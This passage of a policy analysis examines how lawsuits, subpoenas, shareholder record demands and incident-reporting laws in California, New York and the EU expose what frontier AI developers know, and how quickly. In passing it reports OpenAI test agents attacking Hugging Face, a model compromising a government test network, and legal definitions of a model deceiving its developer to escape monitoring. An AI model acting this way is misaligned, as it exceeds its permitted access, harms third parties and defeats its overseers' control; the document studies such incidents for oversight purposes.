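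A plaintiff in a safety case would find several of these points harder. Most of the relevant records, such as test results and launch approvals, are on the developer's servers, and a company that expects a lawsuit must preserve them. The 15 states had reminded OpenAI of that duty in August. A plaintiff can argue more convincingly that evidence may be lost if it consists of logs that the company routinely deletes. In May 2025 the judge in the news publishers' case acted on that risk by ordering OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased. But a preservation order does not require the company to show the evidence to anybody.

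A request for every document about a model's safety would closely resemble Apple's request for all the research on batteries. A request for "the test plan, the final results and the approval memo for this launch" would be more likely to succeed. The plaintiff would still have to justify getting the documents early. A state trying to stop a test or a release could argue that next month is too late, but a family seeking damages for a past death usually cannot.

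The time saved may also be modest. Apple waited three months for its order, and ordinary discovery might have opened soon afterwards. The public does not see the documents either, but the order did reveal Apple's account of a message that one defendant allegedly sent in June 2026, about four months earlier. Very few other disclosures from litigation about AI developers have been so recent, but this one concerns the handling of Apple's devices, not the safety of a model.

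### Injunction hearings

Before trial, a judge can grant a preliminary injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, if the plaintiff will probably win and would suffer serious harm in the meantime. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days. In California, if a government body sues under a law that expressly allows injunctions and shows that it will probably win, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.

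This route helps disclosure because the company has to explain quickly, in sworn statements, what it is doing now. But the company writes those statements, and unless the judge also orders expedited discovery, the plaintiff has few documents to test them against.

A company can also remove the reason for a hearing by fixing the immediate problem. In April 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe asked for an emergency order against OpenAI because of threats from a man who used ChatGPT (*Ex Parte Application for TRO*, 2026). OpenAI said it had identified and suspended the relevant accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Suspending the accounts helps the plaintiff but does not show officials how the company had handled earlier warnings.

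On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups asked the San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They rely on the same Unfair Competition Law as Bonta, and much of their evidence consists of the companies' public warnings about their technology, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

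Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property to sue under that law, although an organisation can sometimes count the resources it spent responding to the conduct. Bonta does not have to show such a loss. If the nonprofits met this requirement and obtained a hearing on a preliminary injunction, the companies would have to give evidence about models they are building today, which no injury suit requires. That is a lot to expect from a case that asks one state judge to halt an industry. California's complaint also asks for an injunction, but the state would have to win the case first unless it sought a preliminary order.

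### Fast-tracked trials

A judge who thinks a case cannot wait may hold the trial early, as Gonzalez Rogers did for Musk's suit against OpenAI. During that trial, a coalition of more than 50 organisations cited the testimony in a letter asking California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to reopen his 2025 agreement with OpenAI (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

Delaware's business court can be much faster. Twitter sued Musk there on July 12, 2022, to make him complete his purchase of the company. The judge agreed to an October trial because the uncertainty was harming Twitter every day and the deal had a deadline. Musk's private texts about the purchase were public by September 29, which was 79 days after the filing. Most of the texts were only months old. He then completed the deal, and the trial never took place.

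That case was urgent because something irreversible would happen on a fixed date. A safety suit about an imminent release might make the same argument, but an ordinary claim for compensation cannot. Injury plaintiffs have a few other ways to get their cases heard sooner. In California, a child under 14 who sues over a personal injury can ask for priority, and the court must then normally set a trial within 120 days. However, a judge running a coordinated proceeding may not have to apply this rule, and a quick trial gives both sides less time to search for documents.

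### Shareholders' demands for company records

Anthropic, Meta, Google's parent company Alphabet, and the company that runs OpenAI's business are all Delaware corporations. Under Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law, a shareholder may inspect certain records for a proper purpose, such as investigating mismanagement. A shareholder who suspects mismanagement must show a credible basis for the suspicion, which takes less evidence than a trial would require. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, the shareholder can ask a judge to order the inspection.

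Since the law changed in March 2025, these demands have mostly reached formal records, such as board minutes and the material that managers gave to directors, and usually not emails. At an AI developer, those records would still show whether the board heard about a safety problem before a launch, which matters to officials. Shareholders normally have to keep the records confidential, but they can use them to draft a lawsuit.

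Section 220 requests can produce many documents, but their contents can be slow to reach the public. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing shareholders obtained more than 600,000 pages this way. In September 2021, almost three years after the first crash, a Delaware judge drew on their complaint to describe a board that had no committee responsible for aircraft safety.

Few people can use shareholder inspection rights against the leading private developers. Investors who need a company's goodwill seldom sue it, and start-ups often ask employees who own shares to waive their inspection rights. More people will be able to use these rights if the companies go public. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to do so. Alphabet and Meta are already public, so their shareholders can try this now.

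### How far the fast cases generalise

California's 118 days is much shorter than the wait in the ChatGPT product liability cases, where the same court approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers almost a year after the first suit. Much of the difference comes from circumstances that may not apply to another case.

Hugging Face, a technology company, noticed the attack on it, told OpenAI and published a timeline, so H, the wait from harm to legal action, could be short. A person harmed by a chatbot may not recognise the harm for months, and the evidence is in a private conversation. Although the agents' posts on the German wiki were public, it took outside researchers to connect them with OpenAI. If an incident left no trace outside the developer, an attorney general would have no reason to send a subpoena unless the law required the company to report it.

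OpenAI's own publications also made the officials' work easier. Alabama used the company's blog post to define the incident and quoted it in several requests, so OpenAI could hardly claim that the requests were unclear. Officials investigating a company that had published nothing would have to ask vaguer questions, which are easier to resist.

This route also depends on the official. Bonta had a large legal staff, a developer based in his state, an agreement that already bound that developer, and a famous case that gave him a reason to act. Attorneys general choose their cases, and a less dramatic failure at a less prominent company might get a letter at most. OpenAI says every major lab faces the same problem, but California's figure of more than 80 incidents covers only one of them. Learning the others' figures would take a separate demand to each.

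One part of the case should transfer fairly well. Bonta's office started from one widely known incident and obtained a count of others that the public had not known about. Any attorney general with a comparable opening could ask a developer for a dated list of similar incidents, with the model involved and the date the company told anyone outside. A company can compile that list in weeks, and officials can check it against what the company has published. The emails and minutes that would explain why the incidents kept happening take longer to get, as the states' investigation of Meta showed, and California does not yet have them from OpenAI.

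## How the prospect of disclosure changes what companies do and write down

A manager who expects that lawyers will in five years read an email about a safety problem may address the problem this week. If companies behave this way, litigation can make them safer before any document becomes public, and the disclosure lag matters less than critics suppose. But the same expectation gives managers a reason to prefer that employees not write such emails.

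### How one email can make a company more careful

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, gave the hopeful version a name. Casper (2023), in *The 6D effect*, describes a "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers". It works in four steps:

1. An engineer emails her manager that a model gives dangerous advice in long conversations.
2. The email becomes a company record that a plaintiff could obtain in discovery.
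3. If the model later hurts somebody in that way, the email helps to prove that the company knew. That strengthens a negligence claim and may justify punitive damages, which a court adds to punish the defendant.
4. The manager realises this, so ignoring the problem is now riskier than it was before she wrote. He has a reason to investigate, fix the model or postpone the launch.

Step 4 works only if the manager expects an injury, a lawsuit and the discovery of the email. Casper thinks a warning from an employee is especially powerful. He advises employees to insist on discussing dangers in writing, and says that AI developers concerned with safety should make it a policy to document all discussions of risk.

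Records can also help a defendant. Ramakrishnan quotes OpenAI's answer to the Raines' suit, in which the company says it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including for effects on users' mental health. A company without test records would struggle to make that defence. Ramakrishnan adds that, under a negligence rule, a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that good testing and safeguards offer some protection in court.

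### The cases behind the 6D effect

Casper cites three cases in which, he says, companies paid because they had ignored documented warnings. Only one of them clearly supports him.

In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), the California Court of Appeal upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over the Pinto's fuel tank. Ford's crash tests had shown that the tank could rupture in a rear impact at about 20 miles per hour, and the results reached the executives who approved the car. At a meeting in April 1971, managers discussed a report on how much Ford would save by postponing repairs. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have protected the tank at roughly the speed of the May 1972 crash that killed the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burned 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. The jury had awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

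Besides the written reports, the evidence included testimony from Harley Copp, a former executive who had run the crash tests and was the main witness on what Ford's managers knew. He described conversations from 1968 or 1969 in which two engineers complained that managers would not change the design if it cost money. Avoiding written records would not have protected Ford from his testimony. The court also held that a company owes punitive damages only if somebody with managerial authority was responsible, so a warning matters more legally once it reaches such a person.

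*Grimshaw* supports steps 2 and 3 but is a counterexample to step 4, because Ford had the test results in writing and sold the car anyway.

In *Hardwick v. 3M Co* (2023), a case about "forever chemicals", the Sixth Circuit ordered the trial court to dismiss the suit because Kevin Hardwick, a firefighter, had not plausibly linked any of the ten companies he sued to the five chemicals in his blood. The case had not reached discovery on the main issues, and the appeal court made no finding about what 3M knew. Casper's account, that the case ended in a ruling against a company that had known of the risks since the 1970s, does not match this decision.

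The third case arose from the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people. BBC News' *Grenfell Tower fire* (2023) reports a settlement of about £150 million across 900 claims, and quotes the claimants' barrister saying that the settlement "does not secure accountability". The parties settled through mediation (Howe, *Bereaved, survivors and locals settle claims over Grenfell*, 2023), so no judge ruled on whether ignored warnings made anyone liable. Residents had published some of their warnings on a blog before the fire, so anyone could read those without discovery.

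None of the three cases shows a company becoming more careful. But court records are a poor source of such examples, because when a company heeds a warning and prevents an injury, there is no injured person to sue it.

### Reputation and money

Ramakrishnan cites evidence that the risk of reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the money they lose. This would support the case for early deterrence, because bad publicity can start with a complaint or an unsealed brief, long before a judgment. His source is a 2019 book by the law professor Brian Fitzpatrick, who relies on a 1983 book about how publicity affects corporate offenders and a 1993 article by the economists Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott about companies that commit criminal fraud.

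Fraud is an imperfect guide to AI accidents because its victims are often customers or investors, who can take their money elsewhere, while a person whose hospital is hacked with the help of an AI model may never have used that model. In 2005, Karpoff, Lott and a third economist found that companies that broke environmental rules lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so there was little sign of a separate reputational loss. Concern for reputation will therefore probably make a developer more careful about harm to its own users, such as children who talk to its chatbot, than about harm to strangers.

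### How delay weakens the incentive

Suppose a developer can remove a known risk with an extra month of testing, which costs $3 million. If it skips the tests, there is a 10% chance that somebody gets hurt and sues. An internal email about the risk would then cost the company $100 million in lost business if it became public. If publication were certain and immediate, skipping the tests would have an expected cost of $10 million, so the company should test. The figures are invented, but they show how three things reduce that cost:

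- **Discounting.** A company that wants a 15% annual return treats a loss of $1 in three years as a loss of 66 cents today.
- **Settlement.** Suppose there is a 60% chance that the case settles before the email becomes public.
- **Staff turnover.** Suppose the manager who makes the decision has a 25% chance of leaving each year and ignores whatever happens afterwards. The chance of still being there after three years is 42%.

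| Expected cost of skipping the tests, in $ million | Email public at once | After 6 months | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the company, if cases never settle | 10.0 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| To the company, with a 60% chance of settlement | 4.0 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| As the manager sees it, with the same chance of settlement | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.1 |

With the chance of settlement included, both the company and the manager have reason to spend the $3 million if the email would come out within six months, but neither does if it would take three years. Settlement weakens the company's incentive more than delay does, while a three-year delay weakens the manager's incentive more than settlement does.

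The table leaves out the cost of the lawsuit itself. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought slow litigation could add to the pressure on companies because of this cost. If the case costs the company $5 million a year, three years of it add about $1.1 million to the expected cost of skipping the tests. That brings the company's total to $3.8 million and makes testing worthwhile again. The manager's total is still only $1.8 million, so slow courts may influence founders who expect to stay for decades much more than the middle managers who run a launch.

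Even a weak threat of a lawsuit can discourage people from writing things down. A company facing an expected cost of $2.6 million has no financial reason to spend $3 million on testing, but it does have reason to ask staff not to email about the risk, which costs almost nothing. A long delay can therefore remove the incentive to fix a problem but not the incentive to hide it.

### How companies avoid creating evidence

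Casper concedes that companies often avoid discussing risks in permanent records, and quotes an article that advises them on preventing "bad documents". A company can also skip a study, bring in lawyers to make the discussion privileged, or let records disappear.

The best-documented example involving safety research comes from Meta. In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court examined four sets of messages between Meta's researchers. The researchers wrote them between November 2022 and July 2023, just after the federal panel combined the social media lawsuits. In two sets, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them. A third set described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health.

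Privilege does not protect legal advice that the client uses to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. In October 2025 Williams ruled that this exception applied and ordered Meta to hand over the messages. She found only probable cause, a fairly low standard, and did not decide whether Meta had committed misconduct. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports that Meta told Bloomberg the discussions were routine and nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings.

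In July 2026 the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to overturn Williams's order, holding that she had made no "clear and indisputable error", according to *Case Updates* (2026) from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that had asked the court to reverse her. A federal magistrate judge was more cautious in May 2026, refusing to apply the same exception to messages in which Meta's lawyers had urged changes to a slide deck. The Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that he still ordered Meta to produce the original deck. Under that approach, plaintiffs can see what the researchers first wrote but not why it changed, and they see nothing if a lawyer's advice stopped the research from starting.

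Meta's researchers left evidence of the advice in their messages to each other. Those messages were 27 to 35 months old when Williams ordered Meta to hand them over, so the effort to limit the evidence was revealed about as slowly as ordinary evidence is.

Google, a frontier developer, routinely limited the records it kept. In his 2024 ruling that Google had an illegal monopoly in internet search, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that the company had trained its employees not to create "bad" evidence. Its internal chats were deleted automatically after 24 hours unless employees changed the setting, and employees copied lawyers into emails that didn't need legal advice. Mehta did not penalize Google for this. The case was about competition, so it does not show that Google's AI researchers avoid writing about safety, but they work for a company where limiting records was normal practice. News publishers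 claim that OpenAI concealed its ability to search its records, which OpenAI denies, but that dispute concerns evidence that already existed.

### Why this is worse for frontier AI

Ramakrishnan starts from the general problem that a company testing a product may find evidence of harm, which plaintiffs can use to prove causation and seek punitive damages. The company therefore has a reason not to test and, once it has a worrying result, not to look further or tell anyone. Fear of bad publicity would create some of this incentive without any lawsuits, but lawsuits strengthen it. Legal scholars have long described the same pattern among makers of toxic chemicals.

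Regulators can order makers of cars and chemicals to conduct tests or recalls, which offsets some of the incentive to stay ignorant. He writes that AI has no such regime, which is part of why frontier AI worries him more. He also cites new California and New York laws that require frontier developers to adopt and disclose safety protocols. Those laws narrow the gap, but describing precautions is less demanding than testing for a particular danger.

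The other feature is that society depends on the developers' expertise. Nobody yet fully understands some of the worst risks, such as AI systems that escape human control or help people make biological weapons. A government can buy a car and crash it if the carmaker skips a crash test, but nobody outside a developer can run a skipped test on a model that the developer uses only internally. Ramakrishnan considers learning about these risks plausibly the most urgent task in governing frontier AI, and finds it "quite disturbing" that tort law can hinder that learning.

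Ramakrishnan and van der Merwe suggested in 2024 that strict liability might help, because records of fault would matter less. Ramakrishnan now thinks it is at best a partial cure and might make things worse. Evidence of bad conduct would still lead to larger awards, and evidence that a model caused the harm would become even more damaging to the company. For example, if a developer keeps a model on its own servers, its logs may show that a hacker used the model. If it publishes the weights, victims may never be able to prove which model the hacker used. Under negligence, the developer has to weigh that advantage against the risk that a jury will call the release careless, but strict liability provides no such counterweight.

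### Gambling while a case is pending

A company that expects to lose everything in court has little left to lose from another accident. It is likely to take further risks in the hope of earning enough to pay its victims and survive, which Ramakrishnan calls a "gamble for resurrection".

Figures from one of his own examples show the problem. A developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. It can choose one of three levels of precaution:

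| Level | Cost | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% |

Moving from basic to comprehensive precautions costs $190 million and prevents $1.8 billion of expected harm. But the company cannot lose more than the $5 billion it has, so under strict liability the move reduces its expected liability by only $45 million. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a better incentive because a careful company might escape liability, but on these figures that is only partly true. Escaping liability entirely would save the company at most $50 million compared with the basic level, which would cover the extra $40 million for advanced precautions but not the extra $190 million for comprehensive ones.

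If the company has already caused a disaster and has an 80% chance of losing everything in the resulting lawsuit, a second disaster would cost it something only in the other 20% of cases. Basic precautions, the cheapest safety measures, would then save it $10 million instead of $50 million. They also cost $10 million, so the company would no longer clearly gain by taking them.

The company has this incentive for as long as the case lasts. Ramakrishnan fears that a developer in financial trouble would race even faster toward superhuman AI. He also notes that negligence law gives the developer some reason for restraint, because new recklessness could prejudice the jury that decides the old case. The pending suits over chatbots are probably far too small to put a leading developer in that kind of financial trouble, so the concern applies to the aftermath of a much larger disaster.

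### Ramakrishnan's remedies

He suggests four changes that legislatures could make. Each would apply to a developer that a court holds liable for causing harm.

| What the developer failed to do | Added consequence |
|---|---|
| Discover and disclose the harmful incident, or take reasonable steps to do so | Extra damages, paid to the plaintiff or the government |
| Employ credible independent experts to investigate such risks periodically | Extra damages, paid to the plaintiff or the government |
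| Employ such experts, where the harm was catastrophic | Officers and directors personally liable for compensation |
| Use a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented a catastrophe | Penalties or extra damages for the company, and personal liability for officers and directors |

The first proposal most directly addresses the incentive to stay ignorant, because a company that avoided looking for harm would pay more than one that found and reported it. Personal liability could also reduce the problem of staff turnover if the law still applied to executives after they left.

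But all four depend on a successful lawsuit, so they share its delays. They could raise settlement amounts, since plaintiffs would have more to threaten, but they would not help if a company hid an incident so well that nobody sued. Ramakrishnan doubts that changes of this kind can adequately offset the incentives that liability creates, which is one of his reasons for wanting ex ante regulation. Two ideas from the 2024 article by van der Merwe and colleagues would take effect earlier: requiring developers to investigate and document risks, and treating that work as evidence that they were not negligent.

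### Measuring which effect is larger

Some visible changes fit the hopeful view that the prospect of disclosure makes companies more careful. Within four months of the Raines' suit, OpenAI had rewritten its rules on emotional reliance and on users under 18. Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, while it was still fighting *Garcia*. Both companies acted before any internal documents from those cases became public. But they were also under pressure from journalists, parents and regulators, so fear of disclosure may not have caused the changes. Outsiders also cannot see when a company decides not to run a test.

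Documents from discovery have the opposite bias because plaintiffs' lawyers publish messages about suppressed research, while a company lawyer's memo urging more tests normally stays privileged unless the company chooses to reveal it.

Comparing one company's testing on different subjects would provide better evidence. Most injury suits against chatbot makers concern suicide, delusions and emotional dependence. If a developer's testing on those subjects grew faster after the first suits than its testing on subjects nobody had sued over, that would suggest litigation encourages investigation. If testing on those subjects shrank, or lawyers began to appear on most messages about it, it would be more likely that litigation discourages investigation. Privilege logs, which list the documents a company withholds as confidential legal communications, could help because they usually give dates, authors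 and general subjects.

An attorney general could ask an AI company for monthly counts of safety tests by subject and for its rules on deleting chats, without anyone having to read private emails. A confidential survey of safety staff could cover what those records leave out. The survey should ask whether their written warnings have ever changed a launch and whether anyone has ever told them not to write something down.

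## How soon a disclosure must arrive to affect frontier AI decisions

About four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, California made public the company's count of more than 80 incidents. That is fast for a legal process. But OpenAI had released a new leading model in the meantime, so the count came too late to affect that release. A disclosure can change a decision only if officials can get it and act on it before the decision closes and before the facts go out of date:

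L + R < W and L + R < T

- **L (disclosure lag)** runs from the harm to the day officials or the public can read what the company knew.
- **R (response time)** runs from that day to the day the officials' decision takes effect.
- **W (decision window)** is the period in which new information can still change a given decision.
- **T (lifetime of the information)** is how long the facts in the document stay true.

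W, T and L are all measured from the date of the harm so that the arithmetic is consistent. If a document is older than the harm, T is shorter by the time between them. For example, if a test result stays accurate for six months and somebody is hurt two months after the test, T is four months.

### Estimating each quantity

The best guide to L is an earlier case that used the same legal route. The estimate should also allow for an early settlement, as happened in *Garcia*. L can be much shorter for investigators with a subpoena than for the public.

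R depends mostly on legal power. OpenAI took four days to withdraw a faulty GPT-4o update because it needed nobody's permission. An attorney general who wants the same result has to persuade the company or a judge, and a judge can take months. Apple, for example, waited 95 days for a limited order on early documents. Officials also have to check a document with the company, which could take about 25 days, the time Alabama gave OpenAI to answer its subpoena.

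W usually has an end date that officials can look up, such as a model's shutdown, the deadline for suing or the close of a legislative session. T matters more than W for decisions that recur. If a company releases a new leading model every 2.2 months, a disclosure that misses one release may be in time for the next, provided the facts still hold.

T is the hardest to estimate. OpenAI updated GPT-4o about every six weeks in the eight months to April 2025, so a finding about how it behaved with users might have stayed accurate for only about six weeks. Facts about a company's practices last longer, perhaps one to three years for a developer growing as fast as OpenAI, though this is only a guess. A fact about the past, such as whether a company filed a report on time, stays true permanently.

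### Four decisions

All figures in this table are in months. The fifth column gives the longest disclosure lag that still passes the test, first under the least favourable assumptions and then under the most favourable.

| Decision | W | T | R | Longest lag that passes | What the result depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or change a model now in use | 10–21 | 1.5–21 | 0.1–3 | None to 21 | Whether updates have already removed the problem |
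| Decide on the next release, from facts about the last model's behaviour | 2.2, then reopens | 2.2 | 0.8–2 | 0.2–1.4 | How often the company releases models |
| Decide on the next release, from facts about the company's practices | 2.2, then reopens | 12–36 | 0.8–2 | 10–35 | How long the practices last |
| Enforce an existing law | 48 | No limit | 1.5–23 | 25–46 | How long the investigation takes |
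| Write a statute or rule | Reopens each session | 36–204 | 12–19 | 17–192 | How long the practices last |

The window for a disclosure to affect a model in use is based on GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT 10 months after Adam Raine's death and will shut down the last developer versions 21 months after his death. For enforcement, the window is the four years California allows for suits under its Unfair Competition Law. States also need time to respond. California sued OpenAI 47 days after its subpoena, and the states that investigated Instagram sued Meta 23 months after announcing the investigation.

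For statutes, the shorter response time is the year from SB 53's introduction in California to the date it took effect. The longer is the 19 months from the New York legislature's vote on the RAISE Act to the date the act takes effect, which excludes the time spent drafting it. The 204-month figure is the 17 years between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, during which some of NASA's habits persisted, and is probably too long for an AI company.

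Four disclosures from earlier cases show how the limits work in practice.

| Disclosure | Lag | Model in use | Next release | Existing law | Statute or rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's count of incidents | 4 months | Possibly | Yes, about practices | Yes | Yes |
| Sworn testimony that GPT-4 skipped a review in India | 42 months | No | No | Only with a quick investigation | Probably |
| OpenAI's records in the ChatGPT product liability cases (forecast) | 47 months | No | No | Only in suits already under way | Probably |
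| Meta's Project Mercury study, in K.G.M.'s case | About 10 years | No | No | Only in suits already under way | Possibly |

Most of these answers hold under different assumptions. If officials count only new model families, a finding about behaviour lasts about 14 months instead of 2.2, and the longest lag that passes rises to about 13 months. The injury suits would still take too long. The federal median of 34.8 months from filing to trial uses up even the most generous allowance for facts about practices, leaving the victim no time to file suit. A suit filed at once and tried as quickly as Musk's, in 21 months, would pass only if the practices lasted about two years or more.

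The result for enforcement is more sensitive to the filing deadline. California's general deadline for suits over statutory penalties owed to the state is one year, and it may apply to some newer AI laws. With a one-year deadline and a quick investigation, the longest disclosure lag that leaves time to sue drops from 46 months to about 10. Only OpenAI's incident count, among the disclosures in the table, would arrive in time. Once a state has sued, though, the deadline no longer matters for those claims, and documents that arrive years later can still decide the case.

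### Slow documents for slow decisions

Documents disclosed too late to affect a decision about a particular model may still inform decisions about the rules. Internal tests at General Motors showed that modest improvements to car roofs would save lives in rollovers, but courts repeatedly let the company keep the results sealed, according to Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2026), in *[Sealed Document]*. A campaigner named Lawlor spent years trying to expose the evidence, until tougher federal roof standards took effect in 2016 (Claims Journal, 2019). The documents still mattered because carmakers were still designing roofs and regulators were deciding how strong future roofs had to be.

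Old evidence can also matter because old products stay in use. In a suit over the death of Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, her parents' lawyers found that GM staff had long known about a faulty ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt. Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2024) note in *Secrecy by Stipulation* that GM had already quietly replaced the switch in newer Cobalts. The evidence did not show a defect in the newer cars, but people were still driving the old ones, and GM recalled about 2.6 million vehicles in 2014. AI developers retire most models within about two years, so this reason to value old evidence is much weaker for AI models.

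The slow decisions about frontier AI mostly concern institutions. Even in 2029, lawmakers might use records of GPT-4o's shortened testing to decide whether to set a minimum testing period or give safety staff the power to delay a launch. Records from several companies would help more, because a statute would apply to all of them.

Legislatures will also have regular chances to use disclosures. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's main definitions. A new office in New York must start suggesting amendments to the RAISE Act in 2028. A disclosure that misses one of these reviews can inform the next. But people can be hurt while lawmakers wait for evidence, as they were in cars with weak roofs.

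### When the first harm is too large

The test counts time from the harm. If a model helped somebody release an engineered virus, it would already be too late to prevent that release, so W would be zero and even a disclosure the next day would fail the test.

The threat of a lawsuit could still make the company careful beforehand, but that incentive is weakest for the largest harms. A company's assets limit what it can pay, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes restrict liability for very large harms because they think unlimited liability would be unfair. A victim may also never learn that an AI system was involved.

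Disclosures about a small accident can help officials anticipate a larger one with the same cause. The attack on Hugging Face did far less damage than a catastrophe would, and what California learns about how OpenAI isolates its test agents could help prevent a worse escape. But some dangers arrive with a new ability, without a smaller accident first. GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network, but the next leading model did so in every run it completed, so there was no incident to disclose before that model existed.

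Officials therefore need some information before any harm occurs. Both state laws require a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. They also require, normally every three months, a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. These summaries fall short of the independent checks that Ramakrishnan wants.

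### Reporting deadlines in California, New York and the EU

All three jurisdictions also require developers to report certain incidents within days. The table draws on the texts of *California SB 53* (2025), from AGORA; the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, from the New York State Senate; and the EU's AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU rules for general-purpose AI |
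|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Since August 2025 |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | The same | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident happened | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm |
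| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymised totals, yearly from 2027 | Anonymised totals, yearly from 2028 | Normally nothing |

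The EU's reporting duty is in Article 55 of the AI Act. The European Commission (2025) distinguishes it from the duty on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Companies may sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and other independent experts drafted its safety chapter. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two of the Code's reporting deadlines: two days if a model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code allows 10 days after a death and 15 after serious harm to health.

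Under these deadlines, officials could have the facts 47 days after an incident, which is less than OpenAI's average of 67 days between leading models. The 47 days include the week that OpenAI reportedly took to notice the attack on Hugging Face, 15 days for a report under SB 53 and 25 days for the company to answer follow-up questions. No litigation disclosure in the case table came soon enough for facts about a model's behaviour to be used before the next release.

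#### Incidents the laws miss

The state laws cover few incidents. A critical safety incident is one of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
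- a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported injuries and probably much less than $1 billion in damage. Only the item about deception could cover it, and even that is arguable. Many of the 80 incidents that California cites may therefore never have required a report. The deaths in the ChatGPT suits probably fall outside the state definitions too, since a chatbot that encourages a user's suicidal thoughts is not obviously out of its developer's control. The EU's rules fit both situations better, because the Code covers deaths and cybersecurity breaches without requiring a catastrophe.

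The timing of a disclosure also depends on what event starts the reporting period. In 2000, Ford and Firestone said they had not been required to tell US regulators about tyre failures linked to dozens of deaths because they had not determined that the problem was a safety defect. Ford had already replaced the tyres on its vehicles in three other countries. Under SB 53, the period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer could make a similar argument. Under New York's law, it can also start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company gains less by putting off a conclusion. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the new office can also write rules requiring more information after an incident.

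The public learns little from any of these reports. CalMatters (2025) explains that nobody can obtain California's incident reports through a records request. The governor and members of the legislature may receive them, possibly without details that companies call trade secrets.

### What lawsuits add to incident reports

A report to either state needs to include only the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use. Officials may therefore not learn why the incident happened or whether staff had warned of it.

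Officials cannot tell from the reports alone whether a company has left something out. California found the gap between 80 and 27 incidents by comparing what OpenAI told investigators with what it had published. In discovery, the state could compare OpenAI's test logs with its reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and internal messages might show the day staff first realised an incident had happened. Without that date, officials cannot tell whether a company met a 15-day deadline.

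Lawsuits can also expose false reassurances. Both state laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. To defeat that defence, a state would usually need to know what the company's staff believed at the time. Both laws also let companies redact the safety documents they publish, as long as they keep the originals for five years. Those originals should still exist if the ChatGPT product liability cases produce records after 47 months, but they might not in a case as slow as K.G.M.'s.

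Private plaintiffs cannot sue under the RAISE Act. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that when a company has broken a law meant to prevent the kind of harm a plaintiff suffered, courts often treat the breach as strong evidence of negligence. An unreported incident uncovered in discovery could therefore strengthen an ordinary injury suit.

An incident report can also help an attorney general by providing a date and a description on which to base a subpoena, as OpenAI's blog post did for Alabama. New York's office must consider passing reports to the state's attorney general.

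### Lawsuits and vehicle recalls

Car safety has a longer record of lawsuits reaching regulators. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees recalls in the United States. *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process* (Reynolds, 2017) compared recalls that followed lawsuits with other recalls and examined six cases in which lawsuits came first, including Takata's exploding airbags, the GM and Chrysler ignition switches, and faulty power steering in the Chevrolet Malibu.

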